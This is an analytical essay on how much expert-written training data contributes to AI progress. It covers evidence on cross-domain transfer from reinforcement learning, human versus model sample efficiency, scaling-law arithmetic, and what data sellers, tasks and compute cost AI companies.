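In 2026 pre-training started improving quickly again. OpenAI attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the work. That research could have produced better pre-training data, but OpenAI doesn't mention paid experts as a cause.

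Anthropic's recent progress also seems to owe a lot to something other than more experts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with staff. In the findings quoted by *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes unreleased models, which may be why Epoch's index of public models showed no comparable change up to June. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounts for most of the acceleration today.

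That finding is about the increase in speed. Experts could still have contributed much of the progress Anthropic was making before the increase, and the AI systems may have spent some of their time building environments around experts' tasks. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

### Greenblatt's 25%

Dwarkesh and Millidge both attribute much of recent progress to expert data. Millidge's best example compares two openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. Their designs are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to training data. However, he says much of Qwen3's data was mathematics, code and test-like questions generated by models, so the comparison is good evidence that data matters but weak evidence that experts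 do. He also proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute, and expected the data to matter more. Dwarkesh and Han ran a similar experiment at small scale and found that it did.

Greenblatt disagrees, and in August 2026 he estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if every AI company held its spending on experts who make or label individual pieces of data at about $100 million a year. The Epoch index, which has been rising by 14 points a year, would then rise by more than 10.5 points a year. His estimate is a judgement and isn't derived from a measurement.

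Greenblatt's estimate is also about the effect of a cap, and $100 million a year would still buy a million hours of expert work at an assumed $100 an hour. Suppose a model gains 10 points a year, with 3 coming from the first $100 million of expert work and 2 from all further spending on it. The cap would slow progress by 20%, in line with the estimate, but removing the experts altogether would slow it by 50%.

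His main reason is that companies seem to spend much more on researchers, and especially on compute for experiments, than on experts. One standard economic model estimates how much spending less on experts could slow progress, assuming that a company divides its money sensibly and that each input's influence on progress matches its share of the budget. If experts take 5% of the budget, cutting spending on them from $1 billion to $100 million multiplies progress by 0.1^0.05, or 0.89, an 11% slowdown. The slowdown is 21% if their share is 10%, and 25% if it is 12.5%.

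The result depends on how easily a company can replace one input with another. An input that costs little can still be essential. If RL compute is mostly wasted without good tasks, and only experts can write those tasks, the cap would hurt more than the model predicts. It would hurt less if staff or AI systems could write most of them.

Greenblatt thinks they can. He thinks most labelling requires generally good judgement more than expertise the model lacks. Checking a revenue table against a reference solution doesn't require a banker, though knowing that a particular bank never assumes growth above 2% does. He also thinks making data is unusually easy to speed up with AI. On transfer, he observes that Anthropic's models keep improving at mathematics and cybersecurity, although the company doesn't seem to hire many specialists in either to label data.

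Greenblatt and Dwarkesh may be answering different questions. Dwarkesh is mostly asking where models' skills come from, while Greenblatt is asking what would happen if companies had less expert labour. Suppose 40% of a year's gains come from tasks that experts wrote, but staff and AI systems could have written three-quarters of those tasks equally well. Without the experts, companies would lose only 10% of the year's gains, even though 40% came from the experts' tasks.

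Greenblatt's question is the more useful one for predicting the effect of hiring more experts. His answer is plausible for programming, where a program can often check the result and companies already employ many programmers. It is less plausible for work that depends on unwritten knowledge, because nobody at the company could supply that knowledge.

### Why open models catch up quickly

Dwarkesh has another argument for the importance of data, based on a report from Epoch that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. By training on a closed model's answers, known as distillation, a rival can copy what the model learned from its data, but not its design details or training tricks. If those were driving progress, Dwarkesh argues, rivals would find it harder to catch up.

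He is probably right that distillation is cheap. In *What I learned this week* he guesses that a trillion tokens might be enough to capture most of what a leading model can do, though he says he has no idea whether that is the right number. At the price of Claude Opus 4.6, a trillion tokens would cost $25 million. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but he points out that a rival can ask the model to show its working in its answer, and can see which files it changes and which commands it runs on a user's computer. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says that distillation can effectively multiply a smaller company's compute several times over. It also reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used distillation illicitly.

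The problem with this argument is that distillation copies a skill regardless of how the original model learned it. If a closed model values companies well because its makers found a better RL method, a rival can train on its valuations without knowing the method. The same is true if the skill came from using a larger model or from examples written by a thousand bankers. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. BERT had learned from books and Wikipedia, without experts writing examples for it.

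Fast software progress would also produce a short lag if the methods spread. With software progress of tenfold a year, a company whose methods are four months out of date could make up the difference by training with about 2.2 times as much compute. Researchers help to keep the gap that small when they publish papers or change jobs. The lag therefore suggests that new abilities are hard for a company to keep to itself, but it is weak evidence about whether experts, researchers or compute produced them.

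### How to isolate the experts' contribution

Comparing existing models is unlikely to show how much of recent progress came from expert data. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a statistical study of 809 language models that separates the effect of compute from progress shared across the field and from advantages specific to one company. Private expert data would count as a company's advantage, along with any secret training method, while data that every company buys would count as shared progress.

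An experiment could better measure how much the experts contribute. A company would train several copies of one pre-trained model to value businesses, using one RL method and a fixed budget. Bankers would write the tasks and rubrics for some copies, while AI systems and ordinary staff would write them for the rest, and the company would spend the money this saved on more compute or more tasks. Half of each group would use task designs from two years ago and half would use current ones, to separate the effect of researchers' improvements from that of the bankers' knowledge. Different bankers would then set new valuation tasks and grade the results without knowing which copy had produced them.

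With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| | Old task design | Current task design |
|---|---|---|
| No bankers | 40 | 52 |
| Bankers | 46 | 60 |

Bankers alone add 6 points, and better design alone adds 12. Together they add 20. The extra 2 points can't be credited to either one alone, because they come from good design making the bankers' work more useful.

To test Greenblatt's estimate, the company would also need copies trained with a tenth of the bankers' hours. If those scored 58 with the current design, the other nine-tenths of the hours would add only 2 points. If they scored 53, most of the benefit would depend on hiring many bankers. The company could convert these differences into compute multipliers by repeating the comparison with several amounts of compute, and repeating it in law, medicine and programming would show whether finance is typical.

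Dwarkesh and Han list the value of new high-quality data, both in pre-training and afterwards, among the questions they want answered. AI companies are best placed to answer it. Anthropic already has measures of data efficiency and estimates of how much progress particular staff members were responsible for, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists these records among the material METR saw.

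## Whether skills taught by experts carry over to other tasks

Suppose bankers teach a model to value companies, and it also gets better at auditing them. Researchers call this transfer. If transfer is strong, a limited set of expert tasks could produce general ability, but if it is weak, AI companies will have to buy data for each kind of work.

People cite the same recent progress as evidence both for and against skills carrying over to other tasks. willdepue attributes OpenAI's large lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to carefully chosen text for mid-training, custom RL tasks and dedicated research teams. Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's progress in both fields suggests that skills carry over, because the company seems to employ few specialists in either field to label data.

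There is little public evidence about who is right. Neither man says how many specialists either company pays or how much it spends on each field. Anthropic's job listings show that it wants targeted data in some professions, but they don't show where its mathematics tasks come from.

Both could be right, because willdepue is explaining why one company leads another and Greenblatt is explaining why a company's models improve at all. If practice at programming raised every company's cybersecurity score by 20 points, and targeted data raised Anthropic's by another 5, most of Anthropic's progress would come from transfer, but its lead would come from the targeted data. That data needn't come from experts, since a researcher can collect programs with known security holes and have software check whether the model has broken in.

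### Training in one subject and testing in another

Experiments on open models give clearer evidence. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with their pre-RL versions. On average, RL raised scores by 2.9 points in the subjects it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points in other subjects. The results varied widely between models. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points in both.

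These models came from different makers who used different methods. To remove those differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, programming, or questions that require knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. No copy improved significantly across the other two areas combined. Training on mathematics did help with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with law, finance or medicine. The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at mathematics and, surprisingly, worse at knowledge questions.

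Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming share a style of step-by-step reasoning, while a legal question and a financial one may have little in common. If that is right, training a model on bankers' tasks won't improve its legal work much. But their model had only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. When they trained a different model, twice the size, on mathematics, its scores in other subjects rose slightly, by 1.4 points.

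Transfer also depends heavily on which subject the model is tested on. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects and tested it on all four. The table gives the change in its score, in points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
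| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model got much better at mathematics whatever it practised, but it hardly improved at logic problems unless it practised them. Yang and colleagues guess that pre-training had included a lot of mathematics and much less of this kind of logic, so almost any RL could bring out mathematical skills the model already had. If so, that would be discouraging for expert data, because transfer would be strongest in subjects that pre-training already covers well, where companies need experts least.

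Some of these gains may also be smaller than they look. Guessing on the four-choice science test would score 25%, yet the model began at about 10%, so it must often have failed to answer in the required form. After training on mathematics it still scored only 20%, so the 9-point rise may come entirely from learning to answer in that form. A similar effect appears in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), where a model's score on a mathematics test it hadn't trained for rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after RL. The model started so low largely because it didn't follow the answer template, which it learned during the imitation stage.

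New training can also damage old skills. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%. When they trained it on mathematics first, its science score reached 41%. A company that taught its model banking one month and law the next might have to include some banking tasks in the law training.

Studies differ on whether training in one domain helps or hurts performance in another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised puzzle scores from 9% to 24% but made a model worse at programming. Hu and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved programming. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on games did poorly at the games but improved at algebra by 21.8%.

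The most useful of these comparisons for professional work may be the one between questions with checkable answers and open-ended requests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that small models trained on ordinary chat requests, with responses scored by a model trained to predict people's preferences, improved at mathematics almost as much as those trained on mathematics problems with checked answers. Open-ended writing improved only with the preference-based scores. Training on expert judgements of open-ended work might therefore help with checkable tasks more than training on checkable tasks helps with open-ended work. However, the models were producing single answers, while professional work such as a valuation takes many steps.

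### Why a task may teach more than a demonstration

Transfer seems to depend a good deal on whether a banker contributes a demonstration or a task with a grader. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by training copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and the other practised with RL, receiving only a signal of whether its answer was right.

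| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Each score is the average of four tests. Imitation taught the mathematics almost as well as RL, but it made the model much worse at tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. It also lowered the programming score from 30 to 22, while RL raised it to 41. A planning test on which both copies of the model improved by more than 50 points inflates the averages for other reasoning. Without that test, imitation adds only about 1 point and RL about 10.

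Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's internal workings and word choice much less than imitation did. This makes sense, because RL reinforces some of the model's own attempts, whereas imitation trains it to write like somebody else.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that use software tools, tested in an unfamiliar field. A model trained with RL kept 96% of its earlier accuracy, and one trained by imitation kept 72%. The model with neither kind of training kept 91%, but it had started out much less accurate.

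So a banker may improve a model's performance on other tasks more by writing a good task than by recording her own spreadsheet work. Demonstrations could still be worth buying for tasks at which the model almost never succeeds. Companies can also mix demonstrations with other data, which neither experiment tried.

### Habits that are useful in many jobs

Unlike solving a mathematics problem, office work requires a model to look things up, use unfamiliar software and notice when something is missing. These skills might carry over to more tasks than knowledge of a subject does.

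*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a skill that would carry over, from a simulated company that sells computer parts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find every order for a product in November. The search tool returned at most ten results at a time. GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. A model that had learned to ask for the next page would do better both in customer support and when searching the garden tool company's invoices.

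Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a company that sells computer parts, using rubrics written by experts. The model then completed 37% of new tasks at the same company, up from 25%. It also improved on outside tests, from 69% to 76% in retail customer service and from 19% to 26% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks in 32 software applications. Some Toolathlon tasks, such as grading coursework or managing a company's servers, have little to do with selling computer parts. The number of Toolathlon tasks that the model completed on all three tries rose from 10 to 19.

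This is the most direct evidence that expert tasks in one job can improve a model at others. However, the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells such tasks, and they didn't compare them with cheaper ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a 9.8-point gain on the same kind of retail test from about 2,000 tasks in synthetic environments, slightly more than Mehta and colleagues achieved. This shows that transfer of this size doesn't require experts, but not that synthetic tasks are better, because the models were different.

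Skills seem to carry over better when models train in a wider variety of environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), small models trained in one of five environments, which included a simulated shop and a household, improved by only about 3 points on average in environments they hadn't seen. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training in one environment often lowered scores in others. In *Agent-World* (2026), by contrast, a model's average score on four outside tests rose from 18% with no training environments to 39% with 1,978 of them, although each addition helped less than the one before.

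That last experiment comes close to testing Amodei's claim that varied environments make a model good at tasks it has never practised. The result partly supports him, since a model can learn something general from many environments. But a score of 39% means the model still fails most of the test, and the diminishing gains suggest that more of the same environments wouldn't be enough for it to pass the rest.

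It isn't clear which kinds of variety are needed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that RL on synthetic tasks with many tools improved a model on three outside tests, while RL on programming and web search alone didn't. By contrast, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that large-scale RL on programming tasks also improved mathematics, general reasoning and other work with tools.

How well a skill carries over also depends on how similar the new task is to the ones practised. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model on artificial problems with hidden rules it had to discover. The model gained about as much on unfamiliar optimisation problems as on the kinds it had practised, 0.63 against 0.56 on the paper's scale. The gains fell to between 0.16 and 0.24 when the researchers changed the structure of the decision or restricted how much the model could explore. By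 analogy, practice at valuing garden tool companies might help a lot with valuing furniture makers and much less with negotiating a takeover.

### Tests of professional work

The best-known test of professional work is OpenAI's GDPval. *DAYJOB* (2026) describes it as having 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. OpenAI has released 220 of them. According to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), the median task takes an expert 2.34 hours and comes with one reference file.

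Leading models now do very well on GDPval. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, gives scores published in October 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 91 out of 100 on 201 GDPval tasks graded against rubrics, though this doesn't measure how often it beat a professional. It did worse on APEX-Agents, for which bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote tasks that involve large collections of files. It averaged 58.5 there and fully completed 43% of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long independent work, it averaged 48 and completed 27%.

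The lower scores might mean that skills learned on short, self-contained tasks don't carry over to longer ones, or just that the longer tasks are harder. Outsiders can't tell what Anthropic included in its training, so scores for the leading models don't measure transfer.

The researchers' own training experiment is more informative. Experts described what they start from, what they decide and what they deliver in a piece of work. A teacher, for instance, might explain how she compares students' answers with a model answer, groups their errors and prepares explanations. Software then searched the web for real files that fitted each description and built about 16,700 tasks in 40 fields, so one expert's description could produce many tasks. The researchers recorded an AI system doing the tasks and trained two open models to imitate it.

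| Model | GDPval score | APEX-Agents tasks completed | Agents' Last Exam tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 45.5 | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| The same, after training | 73.6 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Model that had already had post-training | 79.4 | 12.7% | 14.3% |
| The same, after training | 82.4 | 16.3% | 17.1% |

The first model gained a lot partly because it started without any post-training and could do little. The second model gained only about 3 or 4 points on each test, which better indicates what a company would get today. Because the training tasks covered so many fields, these results are mainly evidence that skills transfer to new tasks, and only weak evidence that they transfer to new professions.

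*GraphForge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether skills carry over to new professions. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,169 examples of office work done by another AI model, covering only 13 of GDPval's 44 occupations. The trained model's Elo rating was 66 points higher, so it should beat the original model in about 59% of comparisons. If training had helped only in those 13 occupations, the trained model would have had to win about 82% of comparisons there to reach that overall rate. Some of the benefit therefore probably reached occupations it hadn't practised.

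Some of what the models learned was specific to the software they practised with. The Tencent and Fudan researchers trained one group of models on records from Claude Code, a program that lets a model read files and run commands, and another on records from a rival program, OpenClaw. On Agents' Last Exam, run in Claude Code, the first group scored 24 and the second 16. On a test that used OpenClaw, the second group led by 6 points. A model that has learned valuation in one spreadsheet program may likewise lose some of that skill in another.

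A better test would use occupations that no training set had targeted. *Joules-to-GDP* describes 83 new tasks in 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as environmental scientist and purchasing manager. The median task takes an expert four hours and comes with six files. If models that excel at GDPval did nearly as well on these tasks, that would be good evidence that their skills transfer, at least until companies started training for the new tasks.

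### How much data a person needs

Weak transfer would matter less if a model could learn each new job from a few examples. A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little data to reach a given level of skill. Forethought thinks AI's poor sample efficiency and weak transfer are probably two aspects of the same problem, since both leave a model weak where data are scarce.

Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, assuming they hear or read an average of 2,000 words per hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this comes to about 210 million words. Ten trillion tokens, the low end of his range for the training data of leading models, is 50,000 times his estimate for a person, and 200 trillion is a million times as much. He makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and even if her previous 16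 years of experience count as training, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

One objection is that billions of years of evolution served as people's pre-training. Dwarkesh replies that the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes, so the genome can't contain the equivalent of a trained network. He thinks evolution found good settings for learning, but learning still happens within a lifetime. This is a persuasive argument that people don't inherit a trained network's worth of knowledge, but good settings could be what makes them learn so efficiently. He adds that evolution can't explain why a model needs so many examples of each new skill after pre-training, when an educated person can learn a programming language without a hundred professors to teach it.

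That second reply is too sweeping, because a model can sometimes learn quickly after pre-training, as the Stanford-led model s1 did from 1,000 worked examples. But s1 was learning mathematics, which its pre-training had covered well, so this doesn't show that a model could learn an unfamiliar profession from as few examples.

Another objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Dwarkesh estimates that counting this sensory data would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would have seen only a thousand times as much. He answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra data can't be what makes people clever. But people who lack one sense still learn through the others, so their intelligence shows that no single sense is essential,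 but not whether people could manage with language alone.

The comparison also understates how much models learn. A young adult knows a language or two and the beginnings of one profession, whereas a leading model's training covers something of nearly every profession and dozens of languages. If that training were equivalent to a thousand people's educations, a 100,000-fold gap would shrink to a hundredfold gap per education. Experts would still be expensive, because the model would need the work of many bankers where a trainee needs one good teacher.

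### Would larger models need much less?

Larger models learn more from the same data, and the human brain is larger than any current model if each connection between brain cells counts as a parameter. Dwarkesh uses rough figures of 100 trillion connections in the brain and 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. Models might therefore match people once they are 20 times larger.

He rejects this on the basis of a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. In the version from the Chinchilla paper, a model's error in predicting text is

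L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the error (or loss), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data.

The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to N × D, so a company with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. If it makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less data, the size term falls by about α% of itself and the data term rises by about β% of itself. At the best balance these changes cancel out:

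α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Now suppose the company could have unlimited parameters. The size term would disappear, and the company could cut its data to a smaller amount, D′, until the data term alone was as large as both terms had been:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, which gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

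With the paper's estimates of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the original data to predict text equally well. A model 20 times as large, with as many parameters as the brain has connections, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5. If models now need 100,000 times as much data as people, an infinitely large model would still need nearly 12,000 times as much.

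The saving depends on how much data the model was trained on. Companies often train a model on more data than this balance recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For a model trained on ten times the recommended amount, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 29. The saving also depends on the exponents, but if α and β were equal, both would have to be as low as 0.06 for it to reach a factor of 100,000. So Dwarkesh's conclusion still follows under reasonable changes to the numbers, provided that the formula holds for models far larger than those used to fit it.

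The formula describes how a particular kind of network learns to predict text. A different learning method could have different constants or follow a different formula, and this one doesn't show how hard such a method would be to find. It measures average error in predicting text, which is a poor guide to how many worked valuations a pre-trained model needs. It also doesn't cover what a model learns from documents it reads while doing a job. Forethought considers this kind of learning much more efficient than training from scratch, although it still has large weaknesses. Dwarkesh infers that people are on a different scaling curve from today's models. If so, making models larger won't be enough, and AI companies will need a better learning method.

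### Trained networks and learning algorithms

Forethought accepts that trained networks transfer badly and that RL still seems to generalise only to a limited extent, but argues that learning algorithms, the procedures that train the networks, transfer very well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero program used the same algorithm to master both games. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. A physicist can't treat patients, but she could have become a doctor by learning in the same way she learned physics. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

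On this view, even if a model doesn't learn law from bankers' tasks, AI researchers, human or artificial, could use a varied set of tasks to develop a more efficient learning algorithm. They could then apply it to law with far less data. Forethought suggests developing the algorithm on one group of digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics, and testing it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software or the online game World of Warcraft. An algorithm that learned all of these quickly would probably learn other office jobs quickly too. Expert data would then contribute to a speed-up in sense 3, even if models learned only narrow skills from it directly.

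The examples are all successes, and they show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but not that it needs little data there. AlphaZero had to play millions of games of Go after mastering chess. It could because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, which nobody can do for a company takeover.

Tom Reed (2026) argues more broadly in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at most things without practising them, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise most jobs. Like willdepue, he thinks greater sample efficiency can't help where the data don't exist. He compares training a model on writing about a job to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. Anthropic's Claude, for example, he says, writes well about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work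 itself.

Experts can fill part of this gap by recording what they do. But Reed argues that some information doesn't exist until somebody acts in the real world. A banker can judge whether a model's $117.1 million valuation of the garden tool company is sensible, but she can't know what a buyer would pay until one makes an offer. A simulation can't reveal the price either, because its designers would already have to know the buyers' preferences. Reed therefore expects AI to acquire most skills through use in the economy, and thinks a system improving itself in isolation would get better at tests without getting much better at the work.

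He describes RL as one patch after another and wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence of anything broader, though he warns readers that his claims are bombastic. This view looks too pessimistic. The results of Mehta and colleagues and of *Agent-World* are some evidence of a broader effect, although the gains are modest and both studies used digital tasks.

Reed and Forethought differ most over whether researchers can develop a good learning algorithm without wide access to real work. Reed doubts it, because researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good algorithm from a bad one, just as evolution had varied problems to select on. Forethought replies that digital tasks are already extremely varied, that companies can check an algorithm on some real work as they go, and that evolution produced human learning without aiming at modern jobs. This is a stronger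 case that researchers could find the algorithm than that AI systems could then skip practice on real work. Forethought itself expects that an AI system would have to learn skills specific to one role by shadowing the person doing the job, as an apprentice does.

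## What expert work costs and how far it can grow

AI companies probably spend about $7 billion a year with outside firms that supply expert data. That estimate comes from willdepue, who gives no source, and it excludes what the companies spend on their own data staff and contractors. The largest sellers' combined sales come to a similar total, although some of the sales figures are much more reliable than others.

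| Seller | Yearly rate of sales | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion | October 2026 | Chief executive's statement |
| Handshake (AI business) | about $1 billion | August 2026 | Chief executive's statement |
| Surge | about $1 billion | January 2026 | Industry analysts' belief |
| Micro1 | $500 million | 2026 | One unnamed source |
| Snorkel | over $350 million | September 2026 | Company's statement |

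These come to about $5.9 billion, without Turing, Scale's remaining business or dozens of smaller sellers.

Mercor's $3 billion figure is one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in November 2026 that the company had sold $250 million of work in its latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Sales over a whole year are lower because the company is growing fast. Mercor sold $614 million of work in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. If it sold $250 million a month in the second half, the year's total would be about $2.1 billion. The rumoured $2 billion that willdepue repeats matches the research firm Sacra's estimate of Mercor's yearly rate of sales in June.

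Most of this money goes to the experts. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Handshake keeps about $300 million of the $1 billion that its chief executive, Garrett Lord, cited on a podcast after it has paid its experts, according to Huxiu's *Handshake AI业务一年从零增长至10亿美元收入，转型成AI训练数据服务商* (2026). At two-thirds of revenue, Mercor's contractors earned about $167 million in the latest month. If they cost $100 an hour, that paid for 1.7 million hours, or about 10,000 people working full time. According to the same rumour that willdepue repeats, Mercor has a few million experts under contract. If so, most of them can't be doing much work.

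The smaller sellers have grown even faster. Snorkel told Reuters that its yearly rate had risen from about $20 million over twelve months, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Micro1's rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, according to Inc. Russia, which relays a TechCrunch story.

But the sellers' growth overstates the market's growth, because some of them took over Scale's customers. Kourabi and Patel, whose estimate for Surge is in the table, put Scale's revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, several other AI companies largely stopped buying from it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they needed. Mercor's yearly revenue rate rose 87-fold between the end of 2024 and October 2026, but the market as a whole probably grew no more than about fivefold, if Scale alone had $1.4 billion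 at the start and the total is now near $7 billion.

### What a task costs

In early 2026, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to people Barber and Denain interviewed. A very complex programming task could cost $20,000, but that was rare. Contracts often came to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter.

The software in which the model works is a separate expense. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, 300 would have cost $6 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the office messaging program. If a spreadsheet program cost the same to copy and bankers wrote 300 valuation tasks for it at $1,000 each, the total cost, including the copy, would be $2,000 per task. If they wrote 3,000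 tasks, it would be $1,100 per task.

A company pays four or five times as much for an exclusive task as for one the seller can also offer to rivals. A valuation task that costs $2,000 as an exclusive would otherwise cost $400 or $500. Companies that insist on exclusive tasks may each pay bankers to write much the same exercises, in which case the industry's total spending would overstate how many different skills the data covers.

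Companies can also save money by hiring experts directly. If a seller keeps a third of the price, a company that employs the bankers itself could buy up to 50% more of their time with the same budget, before management costs. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI is building a team to do this. They believe OpenAI spends more on data than any other AI company.

### Spending on data and spending on compute

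Expert data costs far less than compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or close to $40 billion at a yearly rate. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Actual spending may have differed, but $1 billion would be about a fortieth of Anthropic's present yearly rate for compute and infrastructure.

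Much of that compute serves customers, so a fairer comparison counts only the compute used for research and training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for the part that goes to research and development. OpenAI's research compute would then cost well over twice as much as all the expert data that companies buy from outside sellers.

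These figures allow a rough check on Greenblatt's estimate that progress would be less than 25% slower if each company limited its spending on experts to about $100 million a year. If Anthropic spends the same share of its compute on research as OpenAI does, its research compute would cost about $15 billion. If the two companies also buy $4 billion of expert data between them, that data would be about a tenth of their combined spending on research compute and data. In the budget-share model, that share gives a 21% slowdown, which fits his estimate, although both the $4 billion and the $15 billion are guesses.

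willdepue expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. Starting from $7 billion in 2026, it would have to almost double every year. He thinks companies will start to treat data as equal in importance to compute, but his forecast doesn't depend on that. OpenAI tripled its compute spending in 2026 and Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year, so data spending that merely doubled would become a smaller share of their budgets. Compute can't grow at that rate for long either, since tripling OpenAI's $50 billion every year until 2030 would take it to about $4 trillion.

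Makers of foundation models, the large general models that other products build on, supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor expects their share to fall below a third by 2030, as start-ups and large firms pay for help with testing and training models for their own use. Companies like Mercor could therefore grow a great deal without a matching increase in the data that goes into the best general models.

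Lord expects AI companies to keep buying expert work, even though Handshake's experts only have to teach a model each skill once. He argues that every new generation of models needs harder tasks. That may be true, but harder tasks also take experts longer to write, so some of the extra spending will pay for more hours per task instead of more tasks.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

The best-known claim that human data costs more than training compute comes from Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the combined 2024 revenues of the main data-labelling companies with the cost of the compute used to train leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenues were about 3.1 times as large.

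The two totals cover different things. The revenue total includes all the sellers' work, whether or not it went into those models. As Zhu and Kang acknowledge, the compute total includes only each model's final training run and leaves out experiments, earlier research and building data centres. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

Suppose a company spends $300 million on human data, $100 million on its final training run and $900 million on experiments. Zhu and Kang's measure counts only the final run as compute, so the data costs three times as much as the compute. If compute includes the experiments, the data costs less than a third as much. The wider measure is better for judging what limits progress, because a company needs the experiments to work out how to do the final run.

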